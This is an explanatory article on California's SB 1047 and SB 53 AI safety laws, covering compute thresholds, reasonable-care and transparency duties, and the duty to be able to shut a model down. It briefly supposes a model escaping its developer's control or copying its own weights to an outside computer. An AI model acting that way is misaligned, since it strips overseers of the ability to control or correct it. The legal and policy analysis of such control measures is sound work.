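# California SB 1047's shutdown and reasonable-care duties and their replacement by SB 53

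## What the two bills set out to regulate

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Both bills address the danger that a model might help someone kill large numbers of people or wreck a power grid, or might do something similar without human direction. SB 1047 would have required the companies that develop such models to take reasonable care and to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 requires them to publish a plan for managing the danger and follow it.

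The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that went to Newsom, would have required developers to take several steps before training a model, including building the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", adopting a written safety and security protocol, and taking reasonable care to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The central sentence of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a document on how they approach catastrophic risk. The law calls this document a frontier AI framework, and the developer decides most of what goes into it.

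### Frontier models and the 10^26 line

The AI models at issue here are very large collections of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how an input, such as a question, becomes an output, such as an answer. To train a model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it while a program compares each output with the desired one and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. For example, a company might train a general-purpose model on several thousand legal documents so that it drafts contracts better. This produces a changed copy of the model, often cheaply, because most of the computation went into training the original.

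A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a July hearing, gave OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. All of these now have much stronger successors, so a statute that listed models by name would have gone out of date within about a year.

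Both bills set a training threshold of 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) "integer or floating-point operations", which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster required a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with that minimum capacity would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold at full theoretical speed, which real training runs do not achieve.

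The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the usual reason for counting operations. Progress in AI comes mostly from putting more resources into training, so the frontier models of any given year are generally the ones that took the most computation. A developer can also work out its computing budget before training begins, whereas nobody knows quite what a model can do until it exists. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders could check. Computation is still only a stand-in for danger, and one of the disputes behind the 2024 veto was over how good a stand-in it is.

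### Duties to act and duties to publish

Suppose a state wants to make a sheet-metal factory safer. It could require an emergency stop button on every press. A press without one would violate the law, regardless of what the company's manual promises and even if nobody has been hurt. Or the state could require the factory to publish a yearly report on how it keeps people safe. A factory without stop buttons could comply with that rule as long as its report was honest. Workers, insurers and newspapers could read the report and react, and the owner might add the buttons out of embarrassment, but the law would not require them.

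A substantive duty requires a company to act safely or have a safeguard in place, whatever it has promised or published. A rule that factories must fit stop buttons on their machines is an example. A transparency duty requires a company to publish or report what it does about safety, but largely leaves the content to the company. SB 1047 had both kinds. Besides its shutdown and reasonable-care duties, it would have required developers to publish a redacted copy of their safety protocol and report safety incidents to the state. SB 53 consists mainly of transparency duties. Its requirement that a developer comply with its own framework fits that label least well, because it makes a promise legally binding, as if a factory had to fit stop buttons because its safety report described them. But a developer that promises little has little to comply with, and it can revise the promise later.

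In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed an amendment to SB 53 that would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The committee's analysis described this as "a disclosure requirement only" and pointed out that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to have that ability. A developer that answered "no" would still have complied. The text that Newsom signed does not include the disclosure requirement.

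Much of safety law works through liability after harm occurs. If a press throws a shard over the fence and injures a neighbor, the neighbor can sue, and a court asks whether the owner took reasonable care, meaning the precautions a reasonable person would have taken given the likelihood and severity of the harm and the cost of avoiding it. The prospect of a suit gives owners a reason to be careful earlier, but no court gets involved until someone is injured. By contrast, an owner breaks a rule requiring a stop button on the first day the press runs without one. SB 1047 took the courts' standard of reasonable care and made it a duty that developers owed the public from before training onward. The earlier duty matters considerably for harms on the scale of an epidemic, because a developer may not have enough money to compensate the victims afterward, and compensation can't reverse deaths.

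### From bill to lawsuit

Both bills started in the California Senate and also had to pass the Assembly. Committees hold hearings, publish staff analyses and propose amendments, so the text that reaches the governor can differ a good deal from the one introduced. In early July 2025, for example, the draft of SB 53 applied to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller startups. By the committee's next hearing on the bill, on September 11, the threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's staff analysis for that hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase among changes meant to answer opponents' concerns.

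If the second house changes a bill, the first must vote on whether to accept the changes. The Senate accepted the changes to SB 53 on September 13, by 29 votes to 8, according to the bill tracker LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The governor can then sign the bill or veto it. A veto stands unless two thirds of each house vote to override it, and the legislature did not override Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Governors can also direct state agencies through executive orders, which do not need a vote.

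Both bills rely on the state attorney general to enforce their main duties through civil suits, which can end in a money penalty or a court order but not in prison. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued over any violation and asked for an order to stop it. The heavy penalties were for violations that caused death, injury or loss of property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, they ran up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and for later violations up to 30 percent. For a model just over the bill's $100 million cost threshold, those limits would have been roughly $10 million and $30 million.

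Whether or not harm results, SB 53 makes a large developer liable for penalties if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or departs from its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company large enough to come under these provisions.

### Who comes under each bill, and which harms count

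The California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The developer would have estimated that cost from average cloud-computing prices at the start of training. A fine-tuned version would have counted as a separate covered model, with the company that fine-tuned it as its developer, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set new operation thresholds by regulation.

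Other copies were covered model derivatives, and several of the original developer's duties extended to them. These included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies with altered tools or safeguards, and copies with lighter fine-tuning. The last category included only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was, on its own, neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting mistake, since cheap fine-tuning is an easy way to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

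SB 53 counts the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs) along with those in the first run, according to AGORA's copy of the law. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and then given 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the 10^26 threshold. SB 1047's definition had no clause for adding up stages in this way. SB 53 has a test of company revenue but none of training cost. Only large frontier developers, those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must have a framework. Smaller developers of frontier models must produce a brief report on each model and report serious incidents. A startup with no sales and $200 million to spend on a training run above 10^26 operations would have come under SB 1047 in full, but it has only these lighter obligations under SB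 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; or a fine-tune of such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Over 10^26 operations, later training included |
| Developer | Anyone who trains such a model | Full duties if group revenue exceeds $500 million, lighter ones otherwise |
| Size of harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
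| Listed causes | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model under limited human oversight; harms of comparable severity | Expert-level help with the same weapons; cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model with no meaningful human oversight; escape from the control of developer or user |

SB 1047 called the harms in the table critical harms. It did not define how many casualties counted as mass casualties, so a court would have had to decide. SB 53 uses the term catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to harm of the listed size and kind. Its threshold fell from more than 100 victims in the July 2025 draft to more than 50 in the final text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September summary refers to 50 deaths,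 but the threshold also counts serious injuries.

The causes of harm each bill lists matter as much as the figures. If a gang followed a model's precise instructions to shut down a California power grid and caused $2 billion in damage, that would have been a critical harm under SB 1047. It falls outside SB 53's definition, which lists cyberattacks only when they happen without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 is broader when a model escapes its developer's control. If such a model caused $1.5 billion in damage without doing anything that would be a crime if a human did it, the harm would fit SB 53's definition directly. Under SB 1047, a lawyer would have had to argue that the harm was of "comparable severity" to the listed ones.

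Both bills exclude harm from information that people could get elsewhere, and harm from a model working with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and falls in share value.

### Chronology

- February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- August 28 and 29, 2024: The Assembly and then the Senate pass the final text.
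- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047. He convenes a group of experts to advise on frontier models.
- January 7, 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53.
- June 17, 2025: The experts release their final report, with a statement of thanks from the Governor of California (2025).
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- January 1, 2026: SB 53 takes effect, on the date noted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).
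- September 18, 2026: In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom requests recommendations on a "kill switch" and outside verification, reviving parts of the bill he vetoed, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported.
- November 18, 2026: Newsom releases the recommendations, which include baseline safety standards and state authority to order an emergency shutdown, with the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).
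- December 2026: Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator introduce a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*; KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package of December 7 with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

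## How the safety standard changed in drafting, February to August 2024

The legislature amended SB 1047 ten times between its introduction on February 7, 2024, and its passage at the end of August. The June 5, June 20 and August 19 versions made the largest changes to how sure a developer had to be that its model was safe. The duty to be able to shut a model down had been temporary, and the June 20 version also made it indefinite.

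### The positive safety determination

The bill Wiener introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was based on the concept of a hazardous capability. A model had one if people could use it to cause a harm on a list much like the final bill's, and if that harm would have been significantly harder to cause without such a model.

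Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing a reasonable margin for safety. The developer also had to account for changes other people might later make to the model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

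A developer cannot test a model before building it, so the bill let developers rely on a comparison. A developer could make the determination if it expected the new model to score lower on all relevant benchmarks (standard tests of ability) than a smaller model that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or than a model that already had a determination. A company planning a very large model of mediocre ability might have qualified, but a company trying to build the most capable model in the world could hardly have done so.

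A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model, but it had to protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down, and write and follow a safety and security protocol. It also had to hold off training if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the model. If the results were good enough, it could make the determination then and drop most of these duties. Otherwise, it could still release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

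So "reasonably exclude the possibility" was the standard for an exemption. The protocol had to name tests that could support such a finding, but a developer did not have to pass them to train or sell a model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the confidence threshold for safety among the provisions that opponents had misdescribed. The early drafts were easy to misread because they set one standard for exemption and another for release.

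### The limited duty exemption and its removal

The April 8 text protected developers that made a positive safety determination in good faith and turned out to be wrong. They had to report the error within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until they met the bill's other duties. The April 16 version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), renamed the determination the "limited duty exemption" and said developers "may" rather than "shall" consider whether a model qualified. The test stayed the same.

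The California Legislature's June 5 text changed the test for the exemption. A developer seeking it now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Under a new definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The bill had already required the safety protocol to provide reasonable assurance since February.

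That version of the exemption lasted fifteen days. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a June 18 hearing, proposed removing the exemption, and the June 20 text did so. The analysis quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, a business association opposed to the bill, which argued that developers had to judge a model before training it but could not test it until it was trained, and that this "perpetual catch-22" stopped companies from training frontier models at all.

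The chamber was right that qualifying for the exemption in advance was very hard, since the benchmark comparison was the only route the bill spelled out. But the chamber's conclusion does not follow. Since April, the bill had not required developers to seek the exemption, and those without it could train models under the bill's ordinary duties.

The committee's reason was that the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky, so exempting some of them completely made little sense. This reason is weaker than it looks, because the exemption was the bill's only way to excuse an individual model that proved harmless despite its size. After June 20, the developer of a large but demonstrably harmless model had the same basic duties as the developer of a worrying one.

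### One uncertain test result under each wording

Suppose a developer trains a covered model and hires biologists to test whether it could help someone turn a virus into a weapon. The biologists fine-tune a copy so it no longer refuses their questions, then run 40 sessions. In 39, the model provides only information found in textbooks. In the other, it corrects a mistake in a laboratory procedure, and the biologists disagree about whether the correction would help an amateur much.

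Under the February wording, this developer could not have made the determination. It had to rule out even the possibility that the model might come close to the capability, and one session out of 40 is enough to leave that possibility open. The result would have counted despite the fine-tuning, because the bill included capabilities that experts brought out in that way. This was the strictest of the wordings, though a developer that failed the test lost only the exemption.

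The June 5 wording left more room for argument. The developer might have run several hundred more sessions, found nothing further, and concluded that it had reasonable assurance despite the one odd result. It would still have had to show that the model lacked the capability, no matter how well it guarded the model.

On June 20 the required assurance changed from one about capability to one about risk. A developer now needed a protocol that, if followed, would provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) included this requirement in its July summary of the duties that applied before training. The developer in the example could now have accepted that the model might have the capability, kept it on its own servers, blocked questions about dangerous viruses, and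 argued that the remaining risk was reasonable. That argument would have been harder to make for an open-weight model, because users can strip its safeguards.

In August, reasonable care replaced reasonable assurance. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of three advocacy groups sponsoring the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm. Reasonable care depends on the developer's conduct. A developer with a worrying test result would have had to do what a sensible company does, such as repeat the test, ask a second group of biologists and strengthen its safeguards. If the evidence stayed inconclusive after all this, the developer might have taken reasonable care but still lacked reasonable assurance.

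That makes reasonable care the least demanding of the wordings, but in practice it may have differed little from the June 20 standard. Both standards stopped short of requiring certainty and depended on a judgment about which risks are unreasonable.

The rule on release changed much less. The February version required a developer to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that "refrain" might mean only trying not to, and replaced it with a plain prohibition. The final text kept the prohibition without any reference to care. A developer could therefore have taken every sensible precaution and still have broken the law by releasing a model whose risk a court found unreasonable. In June the bill lost its separate rule against starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained.

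### From a temporary shutdown duty to a standing one

The February version of the bill required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began, and to keep that capability until the model received a positive safety determination. A developer with a clean test result could then have removed the shutdown capability, but the developer with the ambiguous virus result would have had to keep it.

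Only the exemption could end the shutdown duty, so the Assembly committee made the duty permanent when it deleted the exemption. In its analysis, the committee discussed how far a shutdown had to reach, which had worried people who publish or use open-weight models. It did not present the change as an extension of the duty.

The February definition covered all copies and derivatives of a model on computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". It did not say which person, so a developer that had published its weights could fear that it had to be able to stop copies on strangers' machines. The June 5 text limited the definition to the original developer and operators of computing clusters. It also excluded models obtained under a license that was not individually granted or negotiated, which is usually the case with open-source licenses. The chamber called these exclusions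 hard to interpret and insufficient.

The June 20 text defined a full shutdown more simply, as stopping the training of a covered model, the covered model itself, or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of into the model, so that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

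The definition of full shutdown still had two flaws. It limited the derivatives, but not the covered model itself, to those the developer controlled. It also covered stopping "any" of three items (training, the covered model and its derivatives), so halting a training run alone would literally have been a full shutdown. By August 22, the text required stopping "all" of them and also limited the covered model to one the developer controlled.

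### From the Frontier Model Division to the Board of Frontier Models

The introduced bill created a Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, advised the attorney general on violations, and charged fees to cover its costs. More importantly, it could in effect have written much of the safety standard. Developers without a positive safety determination would have had to "implement all covered guidance", which included any guidance the division issued, and their protocols would have had to meet any further criteria the division set.

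The June 20 amendments weakened this power by requiring developers only to consider the guidance, but they also gave the division new powers. From 2027, it could change the amount of computation that made a model a covered model. It would also accredit auditors, and from 2028 developers would need a certificate from one of them before using or releasing a model. Because the division could now affect which developers the bill covered and how strictly it applied to them, the committee moved the division to the Government Operations Agency and put a five-member Board of Frontier Models over it. The governor would have appointed three members, one each from industry, academia and the open-source community, and each house of the legislature would have appointed one.

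In August, Wiener removed the division and kept the board. The Government Operations Agency would instead have set the computing thresholds, issued safety guidance and written binding rules for auditors, all subject to the board's approval. The board grew to nine members, with new seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Members could not have a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

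### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

Much of the August rewrite followed a July 23 letter from Anthropic, a company the bill would have regulated, to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) said that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature adopted all the amendments it proposed.

Anthropic's main objection was that the July text allowed the state to sue a developer over an inadequate safety protocol before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own voluntary safety policy had taken months to draft, and the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It also argued that a state agency with no experience building frontier models might require the wrong precautions.

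The company proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. The letter contrasted developers with the maker of a laptop that a terrorist uses to plan an attack. Courts do not blame the laptop's maker, which has no realistic way to prevent the misuse, but a developer can train a model to refuse.

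*Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that this would remove the bill's main means of preventing catastrophes in advance, and that the courts judging a protocol would have no expertise in AI. A commenter argued that the threat of liability gives a developer worth $5 billion good reason to avoid causing $1 billion in damage, which it could pay for. The developer could not pay for $400 billion in damage, so the threat is far too weak for the disasters the bill addressed. This seems to be the best argument against relying on deterrence alone, and the letter did not answer it.

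The Appropriations Committee passed the bill with Wiener's amendments 11 to 3 on August 15, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The amendments appeared in the August 19 text. The table compares the company's main requests with the text that went to the governor.

| Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but the Government Operations Agency received some of its powers |
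| Before harm, enforce only against a missing or unimplemented protocol, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophe | Accepted in part: penalties only for harm or imminent risk, but court orders possible for any violation |
| After a catastrophe, weigh the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | Accepted, with reasonable care also a duty before any harm |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the division | Accepted, with a copy to the attorney general |
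| Remove references to perjury | Accepted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Accepted |
| Treat a fine-tune as a new model only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million accepted, alongside a threshold of operations |
| Replace deletion of weights as a remedy with secure storage of a few copies | Neither remedy named |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | Refused |
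| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Refused, though with lighter duties for contractors |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused; 72 hours kept |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Refused |

The changes to enforcement are usually described as a narrowing, but they restricted penalties while making it easier for courts to issue orders. In February, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation of any kind. Courts could order a developer to stop or delete a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final text removed this condition from the orders and applied it to the penalties.

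A developer might write a worthless two-page protocol for a model that has hurt nobody and poses no imminent threat. The February text exposed that developer to a large penalty but did not allow a court to order a better protocol. The final text removed the penalty in this case and allowed the attorney general to seek such an order. Calvin noted that existing California law reserves these orders for acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the attorney general might not have obtained one.

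Wiener limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic had been willing to let the state take action against developers before any harm occurred if they failed to publish a protocol, failed to implement it or made false statements about it. SB 53 later set penalties for much the same violations.

In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between its own proposal and the original. It judged that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still saw room for overreach in the attorney general's power to seek orders before any harm occurred, and it was uneasy about the yearly audits due to begin in 2026. Auditors would have had to assess compliance with every duty in the bill, including the duty to take reasonable care, but developers would not have had to follow their recommendations.

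## The shutdown capability in the final 2024 bill

The final text of SB 1047 required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a covered model. The details are spread across a definition, a sentence about critical infrastructure, an item in the safety protocol and a parallel duty for companies that rent out computing power. The bill required the developer to write the conditions for a shutdown itself and did not specify when one had to occur.

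### What had to stop

The bill defined a full shutdown as the "cessation of operation" of three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model controlled by a developer, and all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer. A developer could have complied by halting every running copy without deleting the model's weights, which are files that do nothing until someone loads them onto chips and runs them. The bill also had no rule on restarting, so a developer could have switched the model back on the next day if it still met its other duties.

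Derivatives included copies combined with other software, so the developer had to be able to shut down every product in which it ran the model, including harmless ones. At the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on June 18, 2024, Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the requirement had no limiting principle and could force the shutdown of integrations that posed no danger (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). She was right about the breadth of the capability, but nothing in the bill prevented a developer from turning off one dangerous product and leaving the rest running, and a developer able to shut down all its products could usually do this.

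The definition was less clear for a company with several models. It covered "all" derivatives a developer controlled, without limiting them to derivatives of the faulty model. Under a literal reading, a fault in one model could have required the company to stop products built on its other models. A court would probably have rejected that reading, since developers had to meet the duty for each covered model separately, before training it.

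At that point there are no copies to stop, so a developer would at first have needed little more than a way to halt the training run. It would have needed the rest of the shutdown capability once it started running the model. The duty had no end date. Developers would have had to re-evaluate their safeguards and capabilities every year, and outside auditors would have checked compliance from 2026. The bill did not require a shutdown drill, though an auditor could reasonably have asked to see one.

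The shutdown duty was also worded more strictly than the neighboring duties. Cybersecurity protections had to be "reasonable", and the developer had to take "reasonable care" over its other safety measures, but the shutdown duty had no such qualifier. If the switch failed, the developer could not have defended itself by showing that it had tried hard to build a good one. The duty was similar in this way to the rule requiring a stop button on every factory press, although without harm or an imminent threat the only remedy was a court order to build the switch.

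### Who would have decided to use it

The safety protocol had to describe "in detail the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". The developer also had to carry out its protocol as written, so these conditions would have been binding. For example, if a company had promised to shut a model down within an hour of learning that it had copied its own weights to an outside computer, the company would have broken the law by leaving the model running over a weekend to protect sales.

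The clause on shutdown conditions did not prevent another company from promising to shut its model down only if its board found that mass casualties were imminent. A developer could also change its conditions using a procedure it had written itself. It had to publish the new version within 30 days of a material change, so it could drop a condition weeks before telling the public.

Other parts of the bill put some pressure on developers to write better conditions. An outsider had to be able to check whether a developer had followed its protocol, and a court judging reasonable care could compare the protocol with those of competitors. The bill also banned developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that discovered such a risk in a model already on sale would have had to withdraw it, whatever its protocol said about shutdown. The ban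 came closer to a duty to shut down than anything in the shutdown clause, but it exempted training and evaluation, so the developer could have kept the model running in its laboratory.

The attorney general would have had to persuade a court to order a shutdown, because state officials could not have shut down a model themselves. The June draft had listed shutdown orders among the available remedies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final text instead allowed injunctions and any other relief a court found appropriate, which could have included a shutdown order.

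The final bill required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, a requirement missing from the June draft. It defined critical infrastructure as systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. For example, if a utility relied on a model to schedule its power plants, shutting the model down without warning might cause a blackout. The developer could have given the utility ten minutes' notice or shut down the utility's copy last. The requirement did not forbid a shutdown in such a case or excuse the developer from being able to carry one out.

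A developer can hardly do this weighing well during an emergency. It would have to know beforehand which customers depended on the model and how long each needed to switch to an alternative, but the bill did not require it to find out. Over time, the case for leaving a model on, even when it is misbehaving, also grows stronger as a state relies on it more.

### The separate duty on computing clusters

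Many developers train and run their models on rented machines, so SB 1047 also gave a shutdown duty to the operators of large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

A cluster operator would have complied by cutting off machines, without needing access to the model. The duty also extended to every model such a customer controlled on those machines, whether or not it was a covered model. But operators did not have to write down when they would use this power, and the sentence on critical infrastructure did not apply to them. Earlier drafts had tied the power to an emergency, but the final text dropped that wording.

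Operators faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. Unlike the penalties for developers, these did not depend on harm or an imminent threat. They were small for a company renting out enough chips to train a $100 million model.

In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, found it hard to imagine a future without some rule of this kind. The main argument he had heard against the cluster provisions was that checking on cloud customers is a job for the federal government. The rule also had a large gap, because a developer that trained its models in its own data center was not a cloud customer and would have held the only shutdown switch itself.

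### "Promptly" and "controlled by a developer"

The bill did not define either phrase. It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but the drafters chose not to set a time limit for shutdown. A court would have had to consider what the capability was for. Someone using a model to attack a power grid can do a great deal of damage in an afternoon, so a shutdown that took three days would have been hard to defend. Whether an hour was prompt enough would have been open to argument, and the answer might have differed between a training run in one building and a product running in data centers on three continents.

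The time needed to decide on a shutdown probably counted too, since the developer had to be able to "enact" one promptly. Even a switch that works in thirty seconds doesn't allow a prompt shutdown if the only executive who can authorize it is unreachable.

"Controlled" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the developer could stop a copy itself, had a contractual right to make someone else stop it, or merely owned the intellectual property. The last reading would have covered nearly every copy in the world, because companies often publish weights under licenses that restrict their use. Wiener maintained that the provision covered only models in the developer's possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

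However, a developer can possess a copy without controlling it, or control a copy it does not possess. thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* records that the early June text covered both possession and control, even on machines "remotely provided by agreement". The final text kept only the idea of control. The most natural reading is that a developer controls a copy if it can stop the copy or have it stopped. That reading suits a clause about shutdown, but it is somewhat circular, because a developer that gave up its ability to stop a copy would also escape the duty to be able to stop it.

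### One model in six places

An imaginary developer, Tamarack, spends $300 million to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, which puts it well above both thresholds for a covered model.

The shutdown duty applies from the first day of the training run, even though the run will not pass 10^26 operations until it is half finished, because Tamarack had to have the capability before training began. If Tamarack rents the chips, the cluster operator must also be able to stop the run.

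**The hosted model.** Tamarack runs the finished model on its own servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. This is the clearest case the duty covers, and it worried businesses that build on other companies' models. A witness from a small weather-forecasting firm in San Diego told the June hearing that such businesses could not survive if misuse by strangers might shut down the model they relied on. Customers of any hosted service run a similar risk, since the provider can withdraw it, but a legal duty to prepare for a sudden stop makes the risk more vivid. The one exception was that the bill's requirements did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, so a copy serving a federal agency might have stayed on.

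**The in-house fine-tune.** Tamarack spends $2 million fine-tuning a copy to write code for its own engineers and never sells it. The duty did not depend on release, and the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. But Tamarack's lawyers could have argued that the bill's actual definition excluded this copy, because it left out cheap fine-tunes. The state had a good answer: a copy "combined with other software" was also a derivative, whatever it cost, and a coding assistant has to connect to other programs to be useful. The duty probably covered this copy, but it might have taken a lawsuit to settle the question.

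One copy of the model is with a cloud partner, which runs it on its own machines under license and sells access to it. If the copy needs a digital key that Tamarack can revoke, or if the contract lets Tamarack order the partner to stop, Tamarack probably controls the copy and the shutdown duty applies. If the partner has received the weights outright and may run them as it likes for five years, Tamarack probably does not control it. The cluster duty might not cover that copy either, because it concerned models under a customer's control, and people who only send questions to the cloud company's copy do not control it. A copy that the partner controlled for its own business could therefore have fallen outside both duties.

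**Downloaded open weights.** Tamarack publishes the weights, and 40,000 people download them. The duty would not have covered their copies. The *Section-By-Section Summary* states that copies of a published model that other people use are outside the developer's control. Tamarack would still have had to be able to stop the copies it ran itself. A startup running the downloaded weights on a large rented cluster could have been cut off, because the cluster duty had no exception for open-weight models. No one would have needed the ability to stop a copy on a university's own machines.

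**Stolen weights.** If a foreign intelligence service broke in and copied the weights, the shutdown duty would not cover the stolen copy, because Tamarack would not control it. Tamarack would still have to be able to shut down its own copies. It would also need reasonable protections against sophisticated, well-funded attackers before any theft, and would have to report a theft to the attorney general within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill treated an "escape" of the weights the same way. If the thief rented a large cluster to run the stolen copy, the cluster's operator might be able to stop it.

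### The open-weight objection

Opponents objected to the shutdown duty mainly because of the effect they expected it to have on open-weight models. In an April letter to legislators, CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control. If the law required a developer to be able to shut down every copy, publishing the weights would be illegal in practice, because a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. It could hide a remote switch in the software released with the weights, but users could run the weights with different software.

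The best-known version came from the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, in an August essay for *Fortune*, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill …* (Li, 2024). She worried less about developers' legal exposure than about the people who use their work. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model they had downloaded if they feared it might be deleted. Universities would suffer most, in her view, because their students learn by taking apart open-weight models and their researchers cannot afford to train large ones.

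This argument does not depend on anyone ever using the switch, since even a small chance of losing a model partway through a three-year project may be enough to deter a research group from choosing it. But it assumes that the switch would work on downloaded copies, and by August the bill's authors had been denying for months that they wanted one that did. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this point in a public reply, *Dear Fei-Fei*, in which he understood the latest version of the bill to exempt open models once they had left the original developer's control.

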